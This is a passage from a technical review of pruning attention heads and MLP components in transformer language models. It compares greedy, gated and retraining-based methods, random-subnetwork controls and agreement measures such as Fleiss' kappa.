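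Prasanna and colleagues see a hint of "considerable interaction" in these results. They suggest that with fewer MLPs available, the model has to rely more on its heads. This is plausible, but the same pattern would appear even if heads and MLPs could not compensate for each other. The loop allows a fixed total loss of performance. When it prunes both heads and MLPs, that loss is divided between them, so more of each kind will survive than when it is pruned alone.

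The order of the steps also matters. If the loop removed only about three MLPs on average, the joint phase lasted at most about three rounds. Those rounds would account for about 42 of the roughly 73 heads removed, so the loop must have removed many heads in the heads-only phase. That phase runs before the MLPs-only phase, so it uses the remaining allowance first.

A better test of interaction removes a set of heads, then a set of MLP parts, then both, and compares how much performance drops each time. If heads and MLP parts can substitute for each other, removing both should lower performance by more than the sum of the two separate drops. McCarley, Chakravarti and Sil (2019) report the numbers needed for this comparison in *Structured Pruning of BERT-based Question Answering Models*, though they were interested in speed. Their model was BERT-large, fine-tuned to find answers in Wikipedia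 passages, and they measured its performance by F1, which here reflects how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

The full model scored 84.6. It scored 84.2 without 44% of its heads, 83.2 without 48% of the internal units of its MLPs, and 82.6 without both. The separate losses add up to 1.8 points and the joint loss was 2.0, so the two kinds of pruning hardly interacted at this level. They could still interact when one removes more heads and units, or whole MLPs, as Prasanna and colleagues did.

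### How much other models can lose

Michel and colleagues used a similar loop on heads alone, removing 10% of the original number at each step. Bansal and colleagues applied the method to the much larger OPT-66B. They gave the model each of their 14 tasks as a prompt, with either no worked examples or a few, instead of fine-tuning it. They ranked the components only once, at the start, using gradient scores for heads and direct removal for MLPs, then removed them in steps of 10%.

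| Model and task | Heads removed | MLPs removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 20% | none | not noticeable |
| BERT, MNLI | 40% | none | not noticeable |
| BERT, CoLA and MRPC | 50% | none | not noticeable |
| BERT, SST-2 | 60% | none | not noticeable |
| BERT, GLUE tasks (Prasanna and colleagues) | 78% | none | up to 10% of the score |
| OPT-66B, no examples | 70% | none | small |
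| OPT-66B, no examples | none | 20% | small |
| OPT-66B, no examples | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| OPT-66B, one example | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
| OPT-66B, five examples | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different thresholds for acceptable loss. Much of the gap between 40% and 78% for BERT may come from the difference between "no noticeable loss" and "90% of the full score".

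Even within one model, the share of heads that can be pruned depends on their type. In the translation model, Michel and colleagues could prune the self-attention heads of either the encoder or the decoder down to 20% and still get about 30 BLEU, compared with 36 for the full model. The model depended much more on the heads that connect the decoder to the source sentence, and removing more than 60% of them ruined the translations.

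How many heads can be removed also depends on the stage of training. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller translation model after each epoch, or pass through the training data. In the first two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that all the heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score. The division into important and unimportant heads therefore develops during training.

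Results from OPT-66B are evidence that a greedy ranking of heads doesn't find the best set. Bansal and colleagues removed 70% of the model's heads in two different orders, one based on importance scores for a reading task called ReCoRD and the other on scores averaged over all 14 tasks. The model did better on ReCoRD with the averaged order, so the heads kept by ReCoRD's own ranking were not the best set of that size, even for ReCoRD.

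Removing MLPs seems to do more damage than removing heads in newer models too. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites results from He and colleagues, who removed entire attention layers or MLPs from Mistral, an open language model. Removing all the heads in eight layers lowered average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight MLPs lowered it to 0.534. In a Llama model, average accuracy fell from 0.682 to 0.681 when the heads were removed and to 0.619 when the MLPs were removed. An MLP usually has more weights than all the heads in its layer combined, but the difference in damage is far larger than the difference in weights.

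### Learning which gates to close

A gate is a mask entry $g_i$ that can take any value from 0 to 1. Gates let us choose a mask by training, with the aim of keeping the task loss low with as few open gates as possible. The natural penalty is the number of nonzero gates, known as the $L_0$ norm. Gradient descent can't use it, because the count doesn't change as a gate shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1 and drops only when the gate reaches exactly 0.

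Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, get around this by making each gate random. Every head has one learnable number $\phi_i$, which sets the odds of its gate being open. In each training batch, the computer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and turns it into a gate value:

$$s = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \phi_i}{\tau}\right), \qquad g_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(1+2\epsilon) - \epsilon)\big)$$

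The first step gives a value $s$ strictly between 0 and 1. The second stretches that range slightly beyond both ends, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the gate is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. The resulting distribution is called the *Hard Concrete* distribution, and the constants $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ control its shape. With $\tau = 2/3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a head's gate is fully closed 17% of the time when $\phi_i = 0$ and 92% of the time when $\phi_i = -4$.

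The probability that a gate is closed changes smoothly with $\phi_i$, so gradient descent can work with it. In place of the number of open gates, Voita and colleagues penalise the expected number:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \big(1 - P(g_i = 0 \mid \phi_i)\big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost always open or almost always closed, so the gates directly gave an ordinary mask.

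They applied this to the encoder of an English–Russian translation model with 48 encoder heads. On news text, they removed 38 of the 48 and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, they removed all but four and lost 0.25 BLEU. When they put gates on every type of head, the heads linking the decoder to the source sentence tended to be removed last, which agrees with what Michel and colleagues had found by greedy pruning.

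The penalty controls only indirectly how many heads survive. In *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) found it hard to choose a $\lambda$ that left the number of heads they wanted, and had to add or remove a few by hand when they tested the penalty. Their own method lets the experimenter fix the number of heads, $K$, in advance. It learns a weight for each head, adds random noise to the weights, and keeps the heads with the $K$ highest values. During training, the method replaces this hard selection with a softened version that has usable gradients, and gradually sharpens it.

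Li and colleagues conclude that the greedy method of Michel and colleagues greatly underestimates how many heads a model can lose. BERT still reached about 80% accuracy on MNLI after their method removed more than 90% of its heads, whereas with the greedy method accuracy dropped sharply once more than 40% were gone. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on one MNLI validation set and measured accuracy on the other, so the result doesn't come from tuning and testing on the same sentences.

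Learned gates may do better than other methods because they search better, or because the rest of the model changes along with them. Voita and colleagues trained the encoder's weights together with the gates. McCarley and colleagues kept all the other weights fixed while they trained the gates, which makes for a cleaner comparison. On a question-answering version of BERT-base, random removal failed quickly, the gradient score did better, and $L_0$ gates did best. With $L_0$ gates, they could remove 48% of the heads, or 70% of the MLPs' internal units, and lose less than 5 points of F1. So better searching accounts for at least some of the advantage.

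### When the weights may adapt

The rest of the advantage comes from retraining. A sufficient set found with frozen weights describes the original model, but one found with retraining may not, because the remaining heads may have learned to do what the removed heads did.

In the toy model, a search that lets the weights adapt might keep only head C, even though head C never responded to the word "good" in the original model. That result would be wrong as a description of how the original model worked.

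The effect can be large in real models. McCarley and colleagues tested their pruned BERT-large before and after one more epoch of training. The unpruned model scored 84.6.

| Heads removed | MLP units removed | F1 before retraining | F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 48% | 82.6 | 83.7 |
| 53% | 65% | 80.9 | 83.2 |
| 58% | 74% | 76.8 | 82.4 |
| 60% | 78% | 67.8 | 81.5 |

In the last row, pruning lowered the original model's score by 16.8 points, so the model depended on something that pruning removed. After retraining, the drop was only 3.1 points. If McCarley and colleagues had published only the retrained scores, the removed parts would have looked almost unnecessary.

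They also took a mask learned on one dataset and retrained the remaining weights on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. With 44% of the heads and 48% of the MLP units removed, the model scored 51.7 on short answers, compared with 54.7 for the unpruned model. This is useful for making models faster, and it is evidence about how well a pruned model can be retrained, but it doesn't show which components a model already trained on the second task depends on.

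Voita and colleagues froze the decoder while pruning heads from the encoder, so that the decoder could not take over the removed heads' functions. The remaining encoder heads could still do so, and the researchers found that as the number of heads shrank, some that had mainly attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations.

They then tested whether the pruned layout was enough to train a good model. They pruned models using gates on all 144 heads, counted the heads left in each layer, and trained new models from scratch with the same numbers. A news translation model pruned to 26 heads scored 28.90 BLEU, the new model with the same layout scored 28.41, and the full model scored about 29.6. Starting from the trained weights helped slightly, but the model trained from scratch with over 80% fewer heads scored little more than one BLEU point below the full model. A model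 with 144 heads may still use many more than 26 of them for a task that a model can learn with only 26.

Li and colleagues compared the two designs. In *pipelined* pruning, one trains the model first, then keeps its weights fixed while choosing the mask. In *joint* pruning, one trains the weights and the mask together. Joint pruning did better, especially when few heads were left. This makes it the better choice for compression, but it is also a reason to prefer pipelined pruning for mapping a trained model, because the surviving heads cannot take on new functions when the weights are fixed.

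Recent compression methods let the weights adapt without any ordinary training. Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026), in *Prune, Update and Trim*, remove internal units from each MLP and then adjust the weights of the remaining ones by least squares. Let $X$ hold the values of all the units on some sample text, $X_P$ the values of the units that remain, and $W$ the weights that turn them into the MLP's output. The new weights are

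$$\hat{W}_P = \arg\min_{V} \lVert XW - X_P V \rVert^2 = (X_P^\top X_P)^{-1} X_P^\top X W$$

The remaining units reproduce the output of the full MLP as closely as possible. If a removed unit always had the same value as one that stayed, the remaining unit takes over its entire contribution without loss.

They handle heads with something closer to the greedy loop. They remove heads in groups, because in Llama 3 and Qwen3 several heads share the same keys and values. They score each group by taking it out and measuring the model's *perplexity*, its uncertainty about the next token (lower is better), then remove a batch of groups and score the rest again. With half the weights removed, Qwen3-14B's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.6 to 18.2, compared with 23.5 for the best rival method. On Llama-3.1-8B the rival did slightly better, with 34.8 against 39.3. Both pruned models were much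 worse than the originals, so these maps show which parts are best to keep under severe limits, not a set that is enough for normal performance.

### Opposite pressures on a frozen model

A single run of gate training leaves an ambiguity. A gate may end up open because the model needs that head, or only because nothing pushed it shut. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, resolve this by training the gates again under opposite pressures. They freeze the model, put a gate on every head but not on the MLPs, and minimise

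$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting the correct text $y$ after the prompt $x$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}(G_h) = \ln\frac{G_h}{1-G_h}$ grows as a gate opens and is clipped to keep the pressure on the gates small compared with the task loss.

They first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that common starting point they fit them twice more, once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates open, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them shut. If $G^+$ is a head's gate after the first of these runs and $G^-$ its gate after the second, the labels are as follows:

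| Label | $G^+$ (pushed open) | $G^-$ (pushed shut) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

A *facilitating* head stays open even under pressure to close, because closing it would hurt the predictions. An *interfering* head stays shut even under pressure to open. An *irrelevant* head simply goes where the pressure sends it. With $G^+ = 0.9$ and $G^- = 0.1$, a head scores 0.81 for irrelevance and 0.1 for each of the other two. (The running text of the paper swaps the two gates in the irrelevance formula, which would give this head a score of 0.01.)

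Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The share of heads that scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance was 63% on grammar questions and 65% on common-sense questions, and about a quarter scored that high for facilitation. On mathematics problems, 39% reached that score for irrelevance and 53% for facilitation. Nam and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems need more heads because they involve several steps of reasoning.

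To check the labels, Nam and colleagues switched heads on and off in order of each score, starting from the mask $G^+$. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, removing irrelevant ones changed little, and removing interfering ones made it more probable. This is good evidence that the labels predict what happens in the setting where they were fitted, but they don't show what a head computes, as Nam and colleagues acknowledge.

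"Irrelevant" is also too strong a label for what the method can show. In the toy model, one detector is enough, so pressure to close the gates could shut A and leave B open, while pressure to open them would leave both open. A would then be labelled "irrelevant" and B "facilitating", although the two heads do exactly the same thing. A slightly different run could swap the labels. Nam and colleagues found that many labels changed between seeds, and they recommend fitting the gates several times.

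The same heads can also matter for one way of posing a task and not for another. In a variant of the method, Nam and colleagues trained gates to preserve performance on one prompt format while destroying it on another. One format gave ten worked examples, and the other gave an instruction with a single example. They trained the gates on five simple word tasks and tested them on a sixth. In one test, which asked the model to turn singular nouns into plurals, gates trained to preserve the ten-example format lowered accuracy from 98% to 92% in that format and from 98% to 0% in the instruction format. The separation was less clean in some other cases. When they trained gates to preserve the instruction format instead, accuracy on plurals in that format dropped to 21%.

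### Redundant for one measure

A head can also be unnecessary for a whole benchmark and still do something that the benchmark doesn't measure. For example, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, looked for redundant heads in GPT-2-XL, which has 1,200 heads, and then tested whether removing them affected the model's ability to recite its training data.

They froze the model and trained gates that were always fully open or fully closed. The objective penalised open gates and any increase over the original model's loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured the results on a separate part of WikiText.

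The chosen mask removed 729 of the 1,200 heads, more than 60%, and perplexity on the benchmark improved from 10.08 to 9.16. But the removed heads had helped the model reproduce text word for word. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro had collected 5,540 passages for which the full model, given the first 32 tokens, could produce the next 32 exactly. The pruned model could do this for only 473, a fall of 91.5%.

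Removing 729 heads at random reduced recitation even further, to about 330 passages on average, but it also raised perplexity to 147. At that level, a model can hardly write ordinary text, let alone recite it. The learned mask suppressed recitation while improving the model's predictions on WikiText, so its effect was not just general damage. Two Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, gave similar results. They lost 39% and 37% of their heads, and afterwards recited 2,875 and 3,500 of 20,000 passages.

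The size of the fall should be read with care, because the passages were chosen as ones the full model continued perfectly, so any change to the model could only lower the count. A single different token in 32 counted as a failure, even though the model might still have retained most of the passage. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that other ways of prompting or sampling might recover the text. They do not test whether the pruned models lost other abilities, such as recalling facts.

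They also trained gates on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. The resulting mask removed 558 of GPT-2-XL's heads, and accuracy went from 61.3% to 61.5%. The number of passages the model recited fell from 5,540 to 1,133. The set of redundant heads differed from the one for WikiText, so some heads that were dispensable on one benchmark were worth keeping on the other. GLUE accuracy is a narrower measure than either, and a head that BERT can lose without changing its answers on QNLI may still be needed for something QNLI doesn't test.

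## Retraining tests with good, random and bad subnetworks

A mask that preserves 90% of a model's performance shows that the remaining components are enough, but not that they are special, because many other sets of the same size might do just as well. Prasanna and colleagues therefore compared each good subnetwork with a random one and a bad one of equal size. The good subnetworks did clearly better straight after pruning, but much of their lead disappeared once all three were fine-tuned again.

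### Three subnetworks of equal size

For each task and seed, they built three subnetworks:

- The *good* subnetwork contains the components that the pruning loop kept.
- The *random* subnetwork contains components drawn at random from the whole model.
- The *bad* subnetwork contains components that the loop removed. If the loop removed too few, randomly chosen survivors make up the numbers.

To test a subnetwork "as pruned", they masked everything else in the fine-tuned model and measured the subnetwork's performance. To test it "retrained", they reset its weights, except the embeddings, to their pre-trained values and gave the classifier the same random initial weights as in the original run. Then they fine-tuned the subnetwork again with the rest of the model still masked.

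The bad subnetwork is topped up with components from the good one, so it doesn't consist only of components that pruning removed. On average, the pruning loop keeps about 71 heads and 9 MLPs and removes 73 heads and 3 MLPs. A bad subnetwork with as many heads and MLPs as the good one can take all its heads from the removed ones, but 6 of its 9 MLPs have to come from the good subnetwork.

| Subnetwork | Heads shared with the good one | MLPs shared with the good one | Share of its weights in common |
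|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 35 of 71 | about 7 of 9 | 69% |
| Bad | none | 6 of 9 | 50% |

### Scores before and after retraining

These are the averages and standard deviations over five seeds:

| Subnetwork | MNLI | QNLI | CoLA | SST-2 | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.84 ± 0.00 | 0.92 ± 0.00 | 0.56 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.89 ± 0.00 |
| Good, as pruned | 0.76 ± 0.00 | 0.83 ± 0.00 | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.80 ± 0.01 |
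| Random, as pruned | 0.64 ± 0.19 | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.43 ± 0.11 | 0.69 ± 0.13 | 0.53 ± 0.25 |
| Bad, as pruned | 0.60 ± 0.13 | 0.63 ± 0.06 | 0.34 ± 0.09 | 0.62 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.38 |
| Good, retrained | 0.80 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 0.87 ± 0.07 | 0.75 ± 0.23 |
| Random, retrained | 0.79 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.42 ± 0.23 | 0.89 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.08 |
| Bad, retrained | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.77 ± 0.12 | 0.41 ± 0.11 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 0.61 ± 0.21 |

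Averaged over these five tasks plus MRPC and RTE, the good subnetworks scored 16 points higher than the random ones and 24 points higher than the bad ones before retraining. Retraining shrank these gaps to 3 and 6 points. On MNLI the difference vanished, but on QNLI the bad subnetworks stayed 12 points behind. Prasanna and colleagues also trained the bad subnetworks for six epochs instead of three, but the QNLI score fell from 0.764 to 0.753, and the average over all the tasks also fell slightly.

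The toy model with heads A, B and C produces the same pattern. The loop keeps B and C, which score 100%. A bad subnetwork of two heads consists of A, which the loop removed, and either B or C. With C it scores 100%, and with B it scores 50%, so bad subnetworks average 75%. Random pairs average 83%. After retraining, every pair scores 100%, even though the original model could not do the task without C.

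### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Retrained scores measure how well a subnetwork can learn the task, so only the scores taken before retraining describe the original fine-tuned model. The pruning map can still be meaningful even if the rejected components do the task after retraining, because a model can depend heavily on one set of heads when another set could have learned the same job.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues that if the surviving heads change too much during retraining, they no longer correspond one-to-one to the original heads, so findings about them may not apply to the original model.

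The gap before retraining is therefore evidence about the trained model, but it has weaknesses. The good subnetworks had to keep at least 90% of the full model's performance on the development set to count as good, and Prasanna and colleagues compared them with the others on the same data. New data would give a fairer comparison. They also drew the random components from the whole model without matching the good subnetwork layer by layer, so some of the gap could come from which layers the components are in rather than which heads the loop chose within them.

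The scores behind these averages also vary a lot. On MNLI, the random subnetworks averaged 0.64 before retraining, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Five scores with that average and spread must include one of at least 0.72, so at least one random subnetwork came close to the good subnetworks' 0.76. The retrained scores are imprecise too. The random subnetworks' CoLA average of 0.42 has a standard error of about 0.10, which is larger than the difference between their score and the good subnetworks'.

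Prasanna and colleagues attribute the variation to a poor match between the classifier's initial weights and the rest of the network. They argue that the good subnetworks are more reliable because they were selected for a particular seed by the pruning loop. This explanation fits the scores after pruning but before retraining. It fits the retrained scores less well, because on STS-B the good subnetworks varied far more than the random ones.

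### Redundant components or coarse scores

In an article in The Gradient, Rogers gives two possible reasons why random subnetworks retrain so well. Most components may be redundant, so that almost any large subset contains the same information. Or the components may differ, but the importance scores may be too coarse to detect the differences.

The scores from before retraining limit the first explanation. If most components were redundant in the fine-tuned model, a random two thirds of it should have worked about as well as the good subnetwork, and it did not. Any redundancy would have to be in what the model can learn from its pre-trained weights. The second explanation is harder to rule out, because most components had similarly low scores and it was partly arbitrary which of them the pruning loop removed. Both explanations could be true.

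In the paper itself, Prasanna and colleagues also ask whether the bad subnetworks do well because they contain knowledge of language or because the GLUE tasks are easy enough for any large network. They think the second is more likely. However, one of their own controls shows that pre-training matters a great deal. They gave BERT random weights, applied a random mask of the same size as the bad subnetwork's, and trained it:

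| Network | MNLI | QNLI | CoLA | STS-B | Average of nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Random weights, random mask | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Pre-trained weights, bad subnetwork | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The network with random weights learned something about MNLI but nothing about CoLA. The bad subnetwork's average score is close to the 0.66 of a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, with pre-trained word vectors. So even the components that the loop removed, together with the borrowed MLPs, hold a good deal of useful information from pre-training.

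### Magnitude pruning keeps its lead

The result was different when Prasanna and colleagues used magnitude pruning, which removes single weights:

| Magnitude-pruned subnetwork | MNLI | QNLI | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, as pruned | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Random, as pruned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Bad, as pruned | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Good, retrained | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Random, retrained | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
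| Bad, retrained | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

With magnitude pruning, the good subnetworks nearly matched the full model after retraining, and the random and bad ones stayed well behind. This doesn't necessarily mean that magnitude is a better guide to what the model uses. A random mask over single weights damages every head and MLP at once, whereas a random mask over components leaves each surviving component intact. The good and bad subnetworks also overlapped less, because magnitude pruning removed about half the weights and a bad subnetwork needed few of the surviving ones to make up its size. For most tasks the magnitude-pruned subnetworks were also smaller than the component-pruned ones, so the random and bad selections had fewer weights.

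Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) studied magnitude pruning at about the same time, in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*. Two of them, Frankle and Carbin, had proposed the original lottery ticket hypothesis. The 2020 paper's controls test the mask and the weights separately. For the mask, they trained subnetworks that kept the pre-trained weights but used a random mask. They then kept the mask they had found and trained it with random weights, and also with pre-trained weights shuffled within each layer, to test whether the weights mattered.

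Both the mask and the weights mattered. According to the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2020), the chosen masks could be sparser than the control masks and still match the full model, and the pre-trained starting point was necessary. Prasanna and colleagues report that shuffled weights did worse than intact ones but better than random ones. The reviewers also wrote that a 70% sparse mask found on BERT's pre-training task worked for other tasks, while masks found on individual tasks transferred poorly or not at all. One reviewer asked whether the results would hold for structured pruning. Prasanna and colleagues' results suggest that they hold only in part, since the good subnetworks could be retrained but had little advantage over random ones.

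### Smaller subnetworks with no overlap

Prasanna and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the comparison using *super-survivors*, the components that survived pruning in all five seeds. For most tasks, these contained 10–26% of the model's weights. The bad control was a same-sized set of the components least likely to survive. The random control came from components in neither group, so the three sets did not overlap.

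Before retraining, the super-survivors were almost useless. They scored 0.34 on MNLI, slightly below the 0.35 from always giving the most common label, and 0.56 on QNLI, where the same strategy gets 0.51. They lost an average of about 39 points on the seven tasks other than QQP and WNLI. The average loss of about 10 points that the paper reports applies only after retraining.

The toy model shows why this can happen. If one run keeps A and C and another keeps B and C, the only super-survivor is C, which scores 50% on its own. The components shared by all the maps are then insufficient, even though each run's map is sufficient for its own model.

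After retraining, the results depended heavily on the task:

| Retrained subnetwork | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC | RTE | QNLI | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-survivors | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Bad | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Prasanna and colleagues stress that the controls did nearly as well on six of the nine tasks. They conclude that unique linguistic information is not why the super-survivors survived. But the ties on MRPC, RTE and WNLI are weak evidence, because none of the subnetworks did much better than the trivial strategy on those tasks, so there was hardly any learning to compare. The ties on MNLI and SST-2 are more convincing.

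On CoLA and STS-B, the super-survivors learned the task and the controls barely did. Pruning had therefore found unusually good starting points for learning those tasks, but this doesn't show what the original models did with those components. The result also limits the claim that BERT has no "losing" tickets, which holds better for subnetworks that keep two thirds of the model than for those that keep a fifth.

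### Importance scores against random pruning

Other studies of head pruning show the same difference between results with and without retraining. Choi and colleagues removed heads from fine-tuned BERT models, apparently without retraining them. Choosing heads by gradient score was only slightly better than choosing them at random when 10% were removed (GLUE averages of 86.4 and 85.7), but the gap widened at 30% (84.5 and 79.6) and 50% (79.5 and 69.8).

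Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed random heads from BERT and then fine-tuned it for 10 epochs. The two studies used different models and settings, but the difference is striking. With half the heads removed, accuracy was as follows:

| How half the heads were removed | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
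| Random (Choi and colleagues) | 67.3 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 78.7 |
| Lowest gradient scores (Choi and colleagues) | 78.7 | 85.9 | 82.7 | 87.3 |
| Random, then fine-tuned (Budhraja and colleagues) | 83.0 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 92.0 |

Random removal followed by fine-tuning gave better results than careful selection without fine-tuning afterward. At this level of pruning, someone who only wants a smaller model might reasonably skip the importance scores. The first two rows are more relevant to which heads the fine-tuned model used, and there selection by importance score clearly beat random removal.

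The choice of heads to remove still mattered somewhat after fine-tuning. Budhraja and colleagues also removed all the heads from whole layers. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing them from BERT's middle layers did more damage than removing them from the same number of layers at the top and bottom. When six layers lost all their heads, SST-2 accuracy was 87.8% if those layers were in the middle and 92.3% if they were at the top and bottom. This is a good reason to match random controls by layer.

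A selection rule can also do worse than random choice. Choi and colleagues applied magnitude pruning to whole heads, removing those with the smallest weights. The average score was lower than with random removal at every level they tested. With 10% of the heads removed, it was 72.4, compared with 85.7 for random removal. Magnitude worked well for single weights, but it seems to be a poor guide to which heads matter.

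More recent work also finds that scores help most when many heads are removed. Guo and Sheridan compared their gradient-based method with several random masks at each pruning level on four models. Models pruned with their method usually lost accuracy more slowly, and the gap was wider at higher pruning levels. As a check, Guo and Sheridan removed the highest-scoring heads first, and accuracy collapsed quickly.

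In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) scored GPT-2's heads by how varied their attention was and how much information they shared. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing a random 20% raised it to about 38.0. At 12% or less, random removal sometimes did better.

### Why one random draw is not enough

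The result of a random control depends partly on chance. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Xu looked for the heads that let a model continue a repeated pattern, so that if "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, the model predicts "B". On sequences of random tokens, the intact model got this right 4.05% of the time. Removing 11 heads that attended to the right place reduced its accuracy to zero.

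For comparison, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Accuracy rose to 36.05%. Over eight more random draws, accuracy averaged 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%. A single draw could therefore have suggested either that almost any heads in those layers were essential or that the model was much better off without them. Xu could not find a consistent explanation for the increase.

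The variation depends on the model. In OLMo 1B, another model of similar size, all eight draws fell between 0.75% and 1.95%, compared with a baseline of 1.00%. Xu recommends at least five draws whenever a random control has a large or unexpected effect.

Prasanna and colleagues used five random subnetworks per task, but each came from a model fine-tuned with a different seed, so their standard deviations combine variation from the random choice of subnetwork with differences between the models. Testing several random masks for each seed would separate the two.

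## How agreement between runs is measured

If a pruning mask shows which components a task needs, models fine-tuned with different seeds should have similar masks. Checking this requires a measure of how similar several masks are and a baseline for how similar they would be by chance.

Statisticians had already met this problem in *feature selection*, where an algorithm picks the useful variables from a large dataset and may pick different ones when given new data. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, found at least 15 measures of agreement in that literature. They warn that, with so many available, researchers may favour whichever measure makes their own method look most stable.

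The data form a table with one row per component and one column per seed. Here is a made-up one with eight heads and three seeds, where 1 means that the head survived and 0 that pruning removed it:

| Head | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Times survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| H2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| H3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| H4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| H5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| H6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
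| H7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads kept | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

### Fleiss' kappa

The simplest measure is plain agreement, the share of heads that two seeds treat alike. With $M$ seeds, a head that survives in $n_f$ of them has an agreement of

$$P_f = \frac{n_f(n_f-1) + (M-n_f)(M-n_f-1)}{M(M-1)}$$

which is the share of pairs of seeds that either both keep it or both remove it. For H1, H2, H7 and H8 this is 1. For the other four heads it is 1/3, because only one of the three pairs agrees. The average over all eight heads, $\bar P$, is 2/3.

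Some of that agreement is luck. Two seeds that each keep a share $p$ of the heads at random agree on a head with probability $P_e = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Fleiss' kappa is the agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

In the made-up table, $p$ is 0.5, so $P_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 1/3. Identical masks have a kappa of 1, and random masks average 0. The lowest possible kappa with $M$ seeds is $-1/(M-1)$, or −0.25 with five seeds.

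Nogueira and colleagues prove that for a table of ones and zeros, kappa can also be written as

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{f=1}^{d} s_f^2}{p(1-p)}, \qquad s_f^2 = \frac{M}{M-1}\,p_f(1-p_f)$$

where $d$ is the number of heads and $p_f$ is the share of seeds in which head $f$ survives. The top of the fraction is how much a head's survival varies between seeds, on average, and the bottom is how much it would vary if the seeds chose at random. In the example these are 1/6 and 1/4, which again makes kappa 1/3. They derived this formula by listing five properties that a good measure should have, such as coping with masks of different sizes and averaging zero for random choices. None of the 15 existing measures had all five.

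Plain agreement equals $P_e + \kappa(1-P_e)$. At 50% survival, a kappa of 0.2 means that two seeds agree on 60% of heads, compared with 50% by chance. A head that survives in one seed then has a 60% probability of surviving in another. For a survival rate $p$, this probability is $p + \kappa(1-p)$.

The same plain agreement can correspond to very different kappas. If two seeds agree on 90% of the heads, kappa is 0.80 when each seed keeps half of all heads, 0.44 when each keeps 90%, and −0.05 when each keeps 95%. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the survival rate, especially in comparisons between tasks that allow different amounts of pruning.

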